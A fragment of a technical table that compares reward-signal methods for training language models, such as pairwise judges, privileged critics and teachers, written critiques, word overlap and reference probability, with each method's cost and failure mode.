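| Pairwise judge | The judge | A ranking of its own attempts | 14 to 56 judge calls for a group of eight | The judge's consistent errors become part of the goal |
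| Privileged critic | The network that predicts reward | An existing reward, with less noise | Training and running a second network | Overfitting on small datasets; no help when every attempt fails |
| Privileged teacher | A copy of the policy | Demonstrations, or guidance on each token | Preparing hints, and running the model with and without them | The policy copies steps it can't justify without the hints |
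| Written critique | The judge | Verdicts and its own rewritten answers | Twice as many rollouts, plus the judge calls | The reference leaks into the advice |
| Word overlap | A simple program | A reward for shared wording | Very little | Correct answers in different words lose |
| Probability of the reference | The policy, for scoring only | A reward for reasoning that makes the reference likely | One extra calculation per rollout | Poor signal when the reference is long or one of many good answers |
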